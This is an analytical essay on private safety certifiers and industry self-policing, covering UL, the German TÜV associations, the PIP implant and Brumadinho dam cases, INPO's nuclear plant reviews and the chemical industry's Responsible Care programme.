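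A homeowner has almost no way to judge a circuit breaker. It does nothing visible for years, and if it fails to trip during an overload, the wiring may catch fire. The homeowner relies on the Underwriters Laboratories label, as do the electrician who installs the breaker and the city inspector who approves the panel.

Reliance Electric bought Federal Pacific in 1979 and disclosed the following year that the company had obtained UL listings for many of its breakers through improper and deceptive testing practices. The Consumer Product Safety Commission investigated, and its tests confirmed that some breakers failed UL's requirements for tripping at the correct current. In 1983 the commission closed the investigation without ordering a recall. It said it did not have enough data to decide whether the breakers were a serious hazard in real homes, and that getting the data would cost several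 million dollars, when its entire annual budget was about $34 million. A New Jersey court later held that Federal Pacific had broken the state's consumer fraud law by selling breakers that had not met UL's tests, although the label implied they had.

The label failed in this case, but that does not prove capture, since a manufacturer deceiving a certifier is different from the certifier choosing to look away. Still, UL's system existed to catch manufacturers who cut corners, and it was the company's new owner who exposed the cheating. UL also had less to lose than an insurer, because homeowners and their insurers faced the cost of any fires, while UL faced mainly embarrassment.

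Manufacturers' own test results remained an important part of the system. OSHA's 1995 review described several programmes in which manufacturers did some of the testing. In the most widely used, UL first checked the manufacturer's laboratory, instruments and staff. It then accepted the manufacturer's data, repeated some of the tests at unpredictable times, and reviewed the laboratory at least once a year. Under another programme, an experienced manufacturer could replace a part such as a switch with a comparable one, do its own testing of the change, and keep using the mark while UL reviewed the paperwork.

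OSHA accepted these programmes, and there were good reasons for them. A company should not have to wait months for permission to buy a switch from a different supplier. The surprise tests also gave manufacturers a reason to report honestly. These tests would work less well against a company prepared to rig a test, which is why the Federal Pacific case was so awkward for UL.

### Hoverboards and the missing standard

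UL faced a different problem in late 2015, when hoverboards became a popular Christmas present in the United States. These two-wheeled electric boards ran on lithium-ion batteries, and some caught fire while being charged, ridden or left idle. The Consumer Product Safety Commission counted 52 fires in 24 states between 1 December 2015 and 17 February 2016, with more than $2 million in property damage.

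UL had not certified any hoverboards because it had no standard for the complete product, but a board could contain parts that had passed a UL test. UL "recognises" components for use inside other equipment, a narrower judgment than "listing" a finished product. A sound battery cell and a sound charger can still be dangerous together if the charger doesn't stop when the battery is full.

Early in 2016 UL published UL 2272, a set of requirements for a hoverboard's battery, charger and drive system working together. On 18 February the US Consumer Product Safety Commission told manufacturers, importers and retailers in a letter that hoverboards should meet these requirements. It warned that it would regard any that did not as hazardous and might seize or recall them. That July, companies recalled about half a million hoverboards.

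Cheit found that private standard-setters usually act earlier in a product's life than government agencies do, and then adjust their rules as they learn more. UL acted on hoverboards only after houses had burned, although it then wrote its requirements within a few months. The Consumer Product Safety Commission could enforce those requirements almost immediately, without writing a standard of its own. Before that, an importer could sell an untested board to a customer who did not look for a label, much as manufacturers had sold unlisted irons a century earlier.

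### A laboratory with shareholders

The title page of Brearley's 1923 book describes UL as "organized for service—not profit". On 1 January 2012 the non-profit moved its testing and certification business into a new for-profit company, UL LLC. In 2022 the group reorganised under three names. UL Research Institutes does safety research, UL Standards & Engagement writes standards, and UL Solutions sells testing and certification. The first two are non-profits.

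UL Solutions listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024. The sale raised about $950 million and valued the company at around $7 billion. UL Standards & Engagement sold the shares, received the money and kept control of the company. UL Solutions had revenue of $2.68 billion in 2023, more than seven times UL's revenue in 1997, and a profit of $276 million.

Separate organisations therefore write the standards and do the testing, but the standards writer owns most of the company that earns fees from the tests. A new standard can create business for UL Solutions, and a stricter one can mean more tests. However, the non-profit owner may also resist pressure to cut inspections to improve a quarter's results, since a scandal would damage its main asset. It is too early to tell which effect will matter more.

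UL Solutions still needs OSHA's recognition to certify workplace equipment, and it must show the agency that it is independent of the manufacturers who pay it. The value of its mark also depends on the trust of retailers, inspectors and insurers, who could turn to another laboratory if UL passed many dangerous products.

Manufacturers can also turn to UL's competitors. OSHA now recognises a number of them, many of which certify products to UL's own standards. Competition gives a small manufacturer some protection against high fees, long delays and unfair refusals, which were harder to escape when UL was the only laboratory that most insurers and inspectors knew. It also gives UL Solutions a reason to be accommodating that Merrill did not have in 1917, when a company that failed his tests could rarely get a useful certificate elsewhere.

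## From German boiler associations to TÜV

UL's competitors include Germany's TÜV companies, which inspect cars there and certify products and factories around the world. TÜV stands for *Technischer Überwachungsverein*, or technical inspection association. These associations began by inspecting steam boilers, and the first belonged to the owners of the boilers it inspected.

On 28 January 1865 a boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim, in the Grand Duchy of Baden, killing the attendant and seriously injuring four other men. Baden then had no boiler inspections. The shell had a crack that an inspector could have found in time, according to *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, a local history page from Meile der Innovationen.

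Prussia had official boiler inspections, but they were not very thorough. According to Poerschke's history of German factory inspection, *Die Entwicklung der Gewerbeaufsicht in Deutschland* (1911), a Prussian law of 1856 made owners admit district building officials and pay them a fee. The officials checked that the safety devices worked while the boiler was running, but did not have it emptied so they could climb inside. Owners in several places therefore formed associations to have the inside examined as well.

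Twenty-two businessmen founded a Society for the Supervision and Insurance of Steam Boilers in Mannheim on 6 January 1866. TÜV SÜD, which grew out of the society, praises the founders in its 150th-anniversary book for not waiting for the state to act. But few other owners joined until 1868, when Baden's trade ministry called on every boiler operator to join. The society could then afford a full-time engineer, 29-year-old Carl Isambert.

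On his first tour Isambert found badly designed boilers, safety valves that someone had wedged, and attendants who did not know how to run a boiler safely. A year later he told the members that none of the boilers he had inspected was in acute danger of exploding. The members paid his salary, but he had told them plainly the year before what was wrong.

Boiler operators and shipping companies in Hamburg founded an association in 1869, modelled on the one in Manchester, according to TÜV NORD's *A brief history of the steam engine*. Bavarian manufacturers followed in 1870. Textile manufacturers around Elberfeld and Barmen founded the forerunner of TÜV Rheinland in 1872.

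The Bavarian association reported in 1877 that none of its boilers, by then more than 1,000, had exploded in five years. TÜV SÜD contrasts this with two explosions in 1878 among the Bavarian boilers that state officials inspected. The comparison is weak because it covers different years and omits how many boilers the officials inspected. At the British explosion rate of the time, 1,000 boilers would average about two explosions in five years, and would have none about one time in ten by luck alone.

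### A privilege the state could withdraw

Because the associations had a good reputation, the German states let them take over official inspections. According to the encyclopedia entry *TÜV Rheinland*, owners who joined an association were exempt from state inspection from 1871. Meile der Innovationen dates the states' withdrawal to around 1900. The accounts probably differ because each state made its own arrangements. The states saved money, and companies kept officials out of their factories, which had also attracted members to the Manchester association.

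The small state of Oldenburg set out detailed terms for inspections by boiler associations in its *Bekanntmachung des Staatsministeriums, betreffend die Genehmigung und Untersuchung von Dampfkesseln* (Gesetzblatt für das Herzogtum Oldenburg, 1910). The state's trade inspectors normally examined boilers and had to ensure that none went without regular supervision. The interior ministry could allow an association to examine its members' boilers instead, provided the association did so regularly and carefully, and could revoke this privilege at any time. By 1 April each year, the association had to submit a register with a sheet for every boiler, recording every examination. It also had to notify the trade inspectors immediately when a member joined or left.

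A member of the Manchester association could resign and go uninspected, but an owner in Oldenburg who resigned got a state inspector, so he had little to gain by leaving. An association that was lenient with its members risked losing the privilege, and with it one of the main reasons for owners to join.

The members' fees and dues also made the inspector less dependent on any one of them. Abraham Lismann, the copper manufacturer who first proposed the Bavarian association, ran three boilers. If he had taken offence and left in 1877, the association would have lost about 0.3 per cent of the boilers it supervised. The other members had no obvious reason to want his boilers treated leniently, although all the members might have preferred an inspector who seldom stopped production.

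In Oldenburg, the ministry could in exceptional cases give the same privilege to a single owner who had made suitable arrangements to inspect his own boilers. State officials still checked the plans and tested a new boiler before he could use it.

At first the inspectors largely decided for themselves what counted as a sound boiler. In 1881 the associations agreed with the ironmasters on rules for testing boiler materials, and in 1884 they added rules for calculating the strength of the shell.

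### From members to customers

The states then gave the associations more to inspect. In 1906, Baden began to require an expert's report on every new car and assigned the work to the Mannheim association, which sent twelve boiler engineers to the carmaker Benz for training. The states added lift inspections a few years later.

In 1938 the Nazi government merged 37 inspection bodies into 14 regional ones, gave them the name TÜV and made membership compulsory for companies whose plant required inspection. TÜV SÜD acknowledges that the associations lost their independence. Membership became voluntary again in West Germany after the war, and from 1951 the government's requirement for regular car inspections brought the associations there a great deal of work.

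The TÜVs still had their own territories, and most of their work was required by law. That began to change in 1969, when the Bavarian TÜV bought an electrical consulting firm and became the first TÜV to compete in the open market through a subsidiary. In 1983 the Bavarian TÜV moved into new headquarters under the motto of getting closer to its customers. In 1989 the Bavarian, Hanover and Hesse associations founded a joint company to certify products for manufacturers who wanted a single certifier worldwide.

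The Bavarian and south-western groups merged in 1996 to form the company now called TÜV SÜD. Its first chief executive, Karl Eugen Becker, wanted to follow customers "wherever our advice gives them competitive advantages". By 2015 the company employed more people abroad than in Germany. The other large TÜV groups are TÜV Rheinland and TÜV Nord.

### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland never tested

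From 2001 to 2010, the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants with cheap industrial silicone that was not approved for use in the human body. They ruptured more often than other implants. Up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries received them, according to *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling*, an article from the London barristers' chambers Crown Office Chambers.

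Implants sold in the European Union needed a CE mark, which PIP could use only with the approval of a "notified body", a private certifier authorised by a member state to check such products. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland. According to the law firm CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*, TÜV certified PIP's quality management system (the procedures by which a factory controls its purchases and production) and its design dossier (the file that describes the product). An auditor can find the dossier in order even if the manufacturer fills the implants with a different gel from the one described there.

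In its defence, TÜV has maintained that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process and that it never had to check the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). It also argues that PIP deceived it. After a French ruling in 2018, TÜV called the fraud "undetectable", according to Medical Xpress (2018).

An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence disagreed in February 2021. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the judges thought TÜV should have noticed that PIP had bought far too little gel from its only authorised supplier for the number of implants it made. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 implants a year with 300 grams of gel in each, so it needs 30 tonnes of gel. If the approved supplier's invoices add up to 10 tonnes, the other 20 tonnes came from somewhere else. An auditor could find this out from the accounts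 and production figures without cutting open any implants.

The legal question is whether TÜV had to make that comparison. In a German patient's case, the European Court of Justice held in 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to inspect the products and may rely on the manufacturer's data, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017). But Wery, a Belgian lawyer, points out in *Dispositif médical non conforme* (2017) that the court also held that a notified body with signs of a faulty product must do everything necessary to meet its obligations. A certifier that never compares the invoices with the output may therefore miss the sign that would oblige it to act.

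National courts have ruled both for and against TÜV. A French commercial court held it liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it in 2015, so hundreds of women had to return their compensation. In January 2017 a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of 20,000 plaintiffs, according to DW's *European court rules women have little chance of compensation* (2017). France's supreme court reopened the earlier case in 2018.

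The 2021 ruling in Aix awarded €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, or about €40 million in all. DW's *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants* (2021) reports that three months later the Paris Court of Appeal also found TÜV negligent, in a case brought by 2,700 women. In *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021), TÜV Rheinland stresses that the same court dismissed many plaintiffs' claims. When the supreme court ruled on appeals from both sides in May 2023, the company described the 2021 appeal judgments as "very different decisions" in its *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023).

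German judges were much more consistent. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports more than 240 German decisions in the company's favour and says the last German claim failed in 2023. It says courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims.

The French courts accused TÜV of negligence, which is different from capture. PIP had no need to pressure TÜV, because TÜV did not examine the gel. TÜV may well have done everything its contract and most courts required, but patients could not learn from its certificate what was in their implants.

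### The dam at Brumadinho

TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary cannot make the same argument about scope, because the mining company Vale hired it to assess the tailings dam that failed. The dam held back wet waste from ore processing at Vale's iron mine near Brumadinho. The subsidiary certified the dam as stable in September 2018, and it collapsed at 12:28 on 25 January 2019. The mine's offices and canteen stood directly below it. The official death toll is 270, and relatives also count the unborn children of two pregnant women.

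Much of the public account of what happened before the collapse comes from prosecutors and from people who are suing or campaigning against TÜV SÜD. ECCHR, the human rights organisation that published *Factsheet* (2026), helped to file a criminal complaint against one of the company's employees. According to the factsheet, several firms had refused to certify the dam because of its defects before Vale turned to TÜV SÜD. TÜV SÜD's subsidiary also pointed out defects, which Vale did not fix adequately. Internal emails suggest that the subsidiary's staff feared Vale would end its other business with the subsidiary if it also refused to certify the dam.

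Brazilian investigators concluded that the subsidiary then lowered its standards so that the dam would reach the required safety factor. The safety factor is the ratio of the strength of the material in a dam to the forces that could make it slide. At 1 the dam is about to fail, so engineers require a margin above that. If the required factor is 1.3 and the calculation gives 1.1, the owner can drain or reinforce the dam, or an engineer can choose a method that gives a higher number. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* describes the new method as faulty, which would mean the engineers already had calculations showing that the dam's safety margin was too small.

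A change of method can be honest, since engineers disagree about how to model wet mine waste. TÜV SÜD denies any legal responsibility and has said it believes its subsidiary and Vale complied with the Brazilian laws and standards of the time, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *TÜV SÜD Hit by ‘Significant Damages’ Claim in Germany* (2021). A year after the collapse, it argued that nobody had conclusively established the cause, according to Congresso em Foco's *Brumadinho Justiça aceita denúncia contra Vale TÜV SÜD e 16 funcionários* (2020). Vale at first called the collapse an unforeseeable accident.

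Almost eight years later, the main criminal and civil cases are still undecided. Brazilian prosecutors charged both companies and 16 people in early 2020. Eleven of the 16 worked for Vale and five for TÜV SÜD, according to ECCHR, and one of the five worked for the German parent company. A dispute over which court should hear the case delayed it for years, and hearings began in February 2026. Vale's former president became a defendant again in June, according to Estado de Minas' *Ex-presidente da Vale volta a ser réu em ações pelo desastre* (2026). Witnesses and experts are scheduled to appear until May 2027, according to the Brazilian federal court TRF6 (2026).

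Munich prosecutors expect to finish their investigation by the end of 2026 or early 2027 and have not decided whether to charge anyone. In a separate civil case over the Brumadinho dam collapse, about 1,400 claimants want roughly €600 million from TÜV SÜD, according to their lawyers, Pogust Goodhead, in *Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May* (2026). The claimants sued in Munich because they considered the Brazilian courts slow, but the Munich court has had the case since 2019. After three days of hearings in May, the court was still examining whether the company was liable and planned to hear more witnesses and experts, the firm reports in *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026). On 1 December, Nascimento (2026) reported in *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos*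 that the engineers who had certified the dam would be heard in Munich.

### What had changed since the boiler associations

Client payment was not new, since the owners of the boilers had also paid for Isambert, and he still found fault with them. Shareholder pressure for higher profits was not an obvious cause at Brumadinho either, since an association and a foundation owned all of TÜV SÜD in 2016, according to the company.

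The client's power over the certifier had changed much more. Lismann could have withdrawn three boilers out of a thousand, while Vale could withdraw a whole set of contracts, and if investigators have read the emails correctly, the engineers in Brazil knew it. The firms that refused Vale did their job, but Vale was free to approach another firm and needed only one certificate. Suppose a certifier has a one in five chance of passing a dangerous dam. If the owner can ask four certifiers, each judging independently, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent.

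In the PIP case, the scope of the inspection seems to have mattered more than competition. Isambert and his colleagues examined the boiler itself, while TÜV Rheinland's audit was more like the external Prussian inspections that boiler owners had founded associations to supplement. A practical reason for the narrower check is that an auditor cannot cut open every implant. But an auditor can take a few from the shelf and have a laboratory test them, as Underwriters Laboratories did with electrical goods.

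The certifiers were also less exposed to the harm. A boiler owner who tolerated a poor inspector might lose his own factory, even if it was usually his workers who died. The women with PIP implants had no part in choosing TÜV Rheinland, nor did the people in the canteen at Brumadinho choose TÜV SÜD. The threat of damages could restore some of the incentive to be careful, but the French implant cases took years and produced contradictory results, so a certifier can hardly predict what a careless audit will cost it.

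Distance matters less if the regulator knows when an owner changes inspectors. Oldenburg's associations had to tell the state at once when a member left, so an owner could not leave a strict inspector without the state knowing. A similar rule for dams would require any firm that declined to certify a dam to tell the mining authority why. Vale could still have hired TÜV SÜD, but the authority would have known about the earlier refusals when it received the certificate.

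## Self-policing in nuclear power and chemicals

The American nuclear industry relies on a single private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), to review its plants. Operators therefore cannot turn to another reviewer, as Vale could when an engineering firm refused to certify its dam. The electricity companies founded INPO in 1979, the year part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down, kept all its powers.

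Every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged continuously to INPO, which now has 22 members, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). INPO wrote the part of that report about its own work. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO, takes its title from the fear that holds the members together, which is that another serious accident at any company's plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them.

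### Inspection by colleagues

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. A full review takes 18 to 25 people, some of them engineers and managers from other companies. They watch operators handle simulated emergencies, examine maintenance and radiation protection, and judge how well managers correct mistakes. Since 2021 a smaller team has made every second visit, and its size depends on the plant's record. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025.

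The NRC checks whether a plant obeys the law, while INPO compares it with stricter standards that the industry helped to write. The INPO team scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and presents the results to the company's chief executive at a closing meeting. INPO keeps the scores from the public, but Rees describes annual meetings at which the chief executives learned how one another's plants had scored. The head of a company with a 5 had to face peers who knew that an accident at his plant could ruin their companies too.

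The companies under inspection pay for INPO, as boiler owners paid for the German associations, and their chief executives fill most of the seats on its board. An engineer visiting from another plant might go easy on staff who could inspect his own plant next year. But he also knows where staff at such plants hide problems, and INPO has about 300 permanent employees with no plant of their own to protect. In Gallier (2026), *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, INPO executive Jeff Place maintains that the chief executives on the board expect INPO to be demanding.

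If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO takes the matter to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. Suspension could be expensive because of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants. Its policyholders own it and share one another's losses. NEIL receives INPO's reports on its members, and the results affect their premiums. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of this property insurance at each site, so a company that could no longer supply INPO's reports might have difficulty keeping its insurance and its licence.

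INPO also has a duty to the regulator. If it finds that a plant has broken federal rules, it tells the company to report the violation and makes sure the NRC hears about it if the company does not.

### Sharing the bill for an accident

Reactor owners also share liability for harm to the public. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, partly because the threat of enormous claims was keeping private companies out of nuclear power. The owner of a large reactor must now carry $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident does more harm than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme must contribute up to $158.021 million per reactor, plus a surcharge of up to 5 per cent. The money available for one accident, in millions of dollars, is therefore:

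*500 + 95 × 158.021 × 1.05 ≈ 16,263*

This is also the limit on what the industry owes. Congress would decide what to do about any harm beyond it.

A company with ten reactors could have to pay about $1.66 billion for an accident at another company's plant, so it has good reason to want strict inspections there. But sharing the cost also weakens each company's incentive to prevent accidents at its own plants. If an accident causes $10 billion of harm, the owners of the 95 reactors share the $9.5 billion that remains after the first $500 million, at $100 million per reactor. An owner with one reactor therefore pays 1 per cent of the total, whether the accident happened at his plant or someone else's. If it happened at his, he also loses the plant, and that loss may worry him more than the payment.

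Shared liability can't fully explain why the companies founded INPO. In 1979 each company's share of the liability was only $5 million per reactor, so they probably worried more about losing the public's permission to operate.

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of commercial insurers, provides the first $500 million of coverage. Trout reports that it inspects the plants and adds surcharges to the premiums of riskier ones, and that its ratings tend to agree with those of the NRC and INPO. Trout also cites a 1981 study which found that the insurers' premiums implied a serious accident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government study had estimated one in 20,000. In a country with 100 reactors, that would mean an accident every four years rather than every 200. A later review found the insurers' figure closer to the actual record. The insurers had not simply accepted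 the official estimate, though their premiums may have included a margin for caution and so overstated the risk they believed they faced.

### Asleep at Peach Bottom

INPO's private pressure failed at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's board a 12-page letter about what had gone wrong. Austin, a senior executive at the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC, so one of INPO's confidential judgments entered the public record (Austin 1988).

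In December 1984 INPO's team found that performance at Peach Bottom was getting worse and told the chief executive. The next team arrived early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that "standards of performance at the station are unacceptably low", and thought the managers at the closing meeting were defensive. He went to Philadelphia in April 1986 to raise an incident in which operators had mishandled the reactor's control rods.

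The regulator, the NRC, was also worried. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors, and in November its chairman met privately with the company's chief executive. INPO's inspectors returned that autumn, saw some improvement, and raised the score to 4.

Late in the year the company put six engineers from General Electric on the shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers told the company's managers what they saw, and when that did no good they told the NRC, which ordered the plant to close on 31 March 1987. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, 33 control room operators had slept on the job or neglected their duties. Witnesses told the company's investigators about video games, rubber band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

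INPO kept pressing the company during the shutdown. It formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery, and in August Pate warned a board committee that any improvements were unlikely to last without changes at headquarters. In September INPO rated the plant 5 again. When it presented its findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised the company.

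In his letter to the board, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He blamed senior managers, and objected that the company had punished people at the plant but apparently nobody at headquarters. He also asked the company to show the letter to NEIL, Peach Bottom's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. Austin and the chief executive left their posts soon afterwards. The NRC let the plant reopen in April 1989. The shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine.

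INPO had spotted the problem more than two years before the NRC closed the plant, but three evaluations and repeated warnings to the chief executive did not make the company fix it. Insurance did not make the company fix it either. The company had arranged in November 1984 for NEIL to receive INPO's reports, yet Pate's chronology mentions no action by NEIL before the shutdown. Unlike the NRC, INPO could not close the plant. Pate's demands had much more influence once the company was paying for replacement electricity and needed the regulator's permission to restart.

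INPO argues, plausibly, that plant staff speak frankly only if they trust it to keep what they say private. But secrecy had a drawback here too, because people living near the Peach Bottom plant had no way of knowing that it had received the lowest possible score in 1985.

### Better plants, and a hole in a reactor lid

American reactors have become far more reliable since 1979. In 1980 they produced less than 60 per cent of the electricity they could have generated by running at full power all year. INPO reports that the median plant's capability, a slightly different measure, is now above 93 per cent, and that radiation doses and accidents among workers are close to record lows.

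It is hard to know how much INPO contributed to this. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a paper from the industry's trade association, credits INPO along with the companies themselves, a strong regulator, and the NRC's decision to concentrate on the largest risks. Competition in electricity markets gave many owners another reason to keep their plants running. Researchers also cannot compare members with non-members, because every operator joined.

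Reliable plants can also be unsafe. In March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick was holding in the high-pressure cooling water. The acid had been leaking for years, and INPO's regular evaluations had not prevented the damage. The NRC had done little better. It had wanted the owner to inspect the nozzles by the end of 2001, but agreed to let the plant keep running until February.

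A plant that rarely stops is usually well maintained, so high output is a reasonable sign of safety most of the time. At Davis-Besse, however, the safest choice was to shut down the reactor to clean and inspect its lid, which meant losing output. Victorian mill owners had put off emptying their boilers to avoid a similar loss.

In 2003 INPO started a programme of special visits to look for leaks and corrosion of this kind. In 2004 it issued a guide for its members, *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*. INPO could spread the lesson to every American plant quickly, but it did so only after the near miss.

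Outsiders still have trouble judging how INPO's members are doing. INPO aims to halve the number of events that could lead to more serious ones by 2030. In a text dated January 2025, it called this target "challenging". A year later Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten its annual targets every year. Both statements may be true, but the public cannot check them against the plants' scores.

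### Responsible Care

The chemical industry had its own disaster in December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Canadian chemical producers started the Responsible Care programme in the mid-1980s, and the American industry adopted it in 1989. By 2000 it had spread to 45 countries, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

American chemical companies were worried about their reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Except for those who lived near a plant, people did not distinguish between companies. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

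The programme was very different from INPO. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes its first decade. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade body with about 180 members, made participation a condition of membership. A company had to accept ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes required it to have programmes, staff and goals, but it set the goals itself. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste but didn't specify how much. A company could comply by redesigning a factory or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices.

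Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. No outsider had to check the grades. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

Scholars disagreed about whether this could work. Some thought companies would improve even without penalties, because they would learn from one another and their executives would be embarrassed to fall behind. Others expected adverse selection, in which dirty companies join to improve their image, and moral hazard, in which members adopt the codes on paper but save the cost of following them. Membership might then act as what King and Lenox called a "smoke screen", making it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad.

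### Did members pollute less?

American factories have to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. In a direct comparison, members reduced their pollution more slowly. A second model, which compared each plant with itself before and after its owner's membership changed, showed no statistically significant effect.

Neither result is conclusive. Companies that found it hard to reduce pollution might have been keener to join, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. The second model deals with that problem but relies on the few plants whose status changed. It also uses unreliable figures for changes in production, because a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report the ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80.

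Two economists, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, tried to do better. Their model, in simplified form, is:

*pollution = a × past pollution + b × plant and company traits + d × membership + everything else*

They wanted to estimate *d*, the effect of membership, but "everything else" may include the reasons why a company joined. They therefore looked for circumstances that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant they were studying. In their example, political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join, which would also make its Louisiana plant a member, although nobody had put pressure on Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant then became cleaner than similar plants outside the programme, the difference would be due to membership. This reasoning fails if Dow develops a cleaner process in New Jersey and also uses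 it in Louisiana. The economists ran statistical checks for this, but such checks cannot rule it out.

An early version of the study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, examined 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. On average, membership did not reduce pollution relative to a plant's output, which was estimated roughly from its number of employees. In several versions of the model, members' air pollution, weighted by toxicity, rose by 7 to 9 per cent relative to comparable non-members. The published paper, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies and reports a larger increase of 15.1 per cent. Pollution from all the plants in that sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase from joining offset nearly four years of that decline.

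The size of the increase depends on the sample and the model, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But neither version found that the average member became cleaner. Membership may have made some companies worse by reducing inspections and attention from campaigners, although the studies do not show that this happened.

The same economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* examines accidents that companies had to report to OSHA because somebody had died or at least three people had gone to hospital. The published results, in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), show that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by around two-thirds. A company has its own reasons to avoid an explosion, which wrecks its plant and kills its workers,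 so advice from other members may have been enough to help it do so. Cutting pollution often costs a company money and mainly benefits its neighbours, so advice alone would achieve less.

### Outside auditors arrive

Quality Digest reports that by 2002 only 25 per cent of the programme's requirements still went beyond the law, compared with 87 per cent in 1988, and that outsiders were calling for independent oversight. Lenox's research attracted attention that autumn. Yosie, a defender of the programme, replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an independent auditor.

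This was the change critics had wanted, but it seems to have made little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members with other chemical plants. They found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions.

*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, covers 1,136 facilities over the same years. It compares the change in members' accident records after 2005 with the change among non-members, and again finds no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so a study of this size could miss a modest improvement. If the programme had already prevented many accidents, the auditors may also have had fewer left to prevent.

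The auditors were certifying a management system, and a chemical company can have excellent procedures for setting targets and still choose easy ones. TÜV Rheinland had done much the same for PIP's breast implants, and its certificate gave no information about the gel inside them.

Nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo outside audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024). Since 2017, members' emissions of sulphur oxides have fallen by 45 per cent and those of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2 per cent. The rise may be due to a 14 per cent increase in the number of facilities reporting those pollutants. Neither change can be attributed to the programme without figures for comparable non-members.

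### Why the nuclear companies listened

| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 22 companies | About 180 companies |
| Who checks | INPO's staff and engineers from other members | The company itself |
| Strongest penalty | Suspension, which could endanger the company's insurance | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 |
| Cost of another member's accident | Up to $166 million per reactor, and perhaps tougher regulation | A worse reputation, and perhaps tougher regulation |

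Judging by Peach Bottom, the regulator's power to close a plant mattered most. INPO's scores and the link to insurance were already in place, and the company ignored them for more than two years. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. A chemical company that neglected Responsible Care faced no comparable threat. It still had to obey environmental law, but the codes were supposed to achieve more than the law required.

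The small number of members also helped. Twenty-two chief executives can know which plant is the worst and put pressure on the person responsible, which is much harder with 180. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues are counting on similarly small numbers when they suggest a mutual insurer for frontier AI developers in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). Most electricity companies in 1979 were also regional monopolies, so they lost little by sharing their methods. Chemical companies competed for the same customers, and antitrust law limited how far they could act together to punish a member.

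Shared liability probably strengthened INPO later, as the contributions grew, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the other factors. The two industries' results are also not strictly comparable, because researchers tested Responsible Care against plants outside it, and INPO has never been tested that way.

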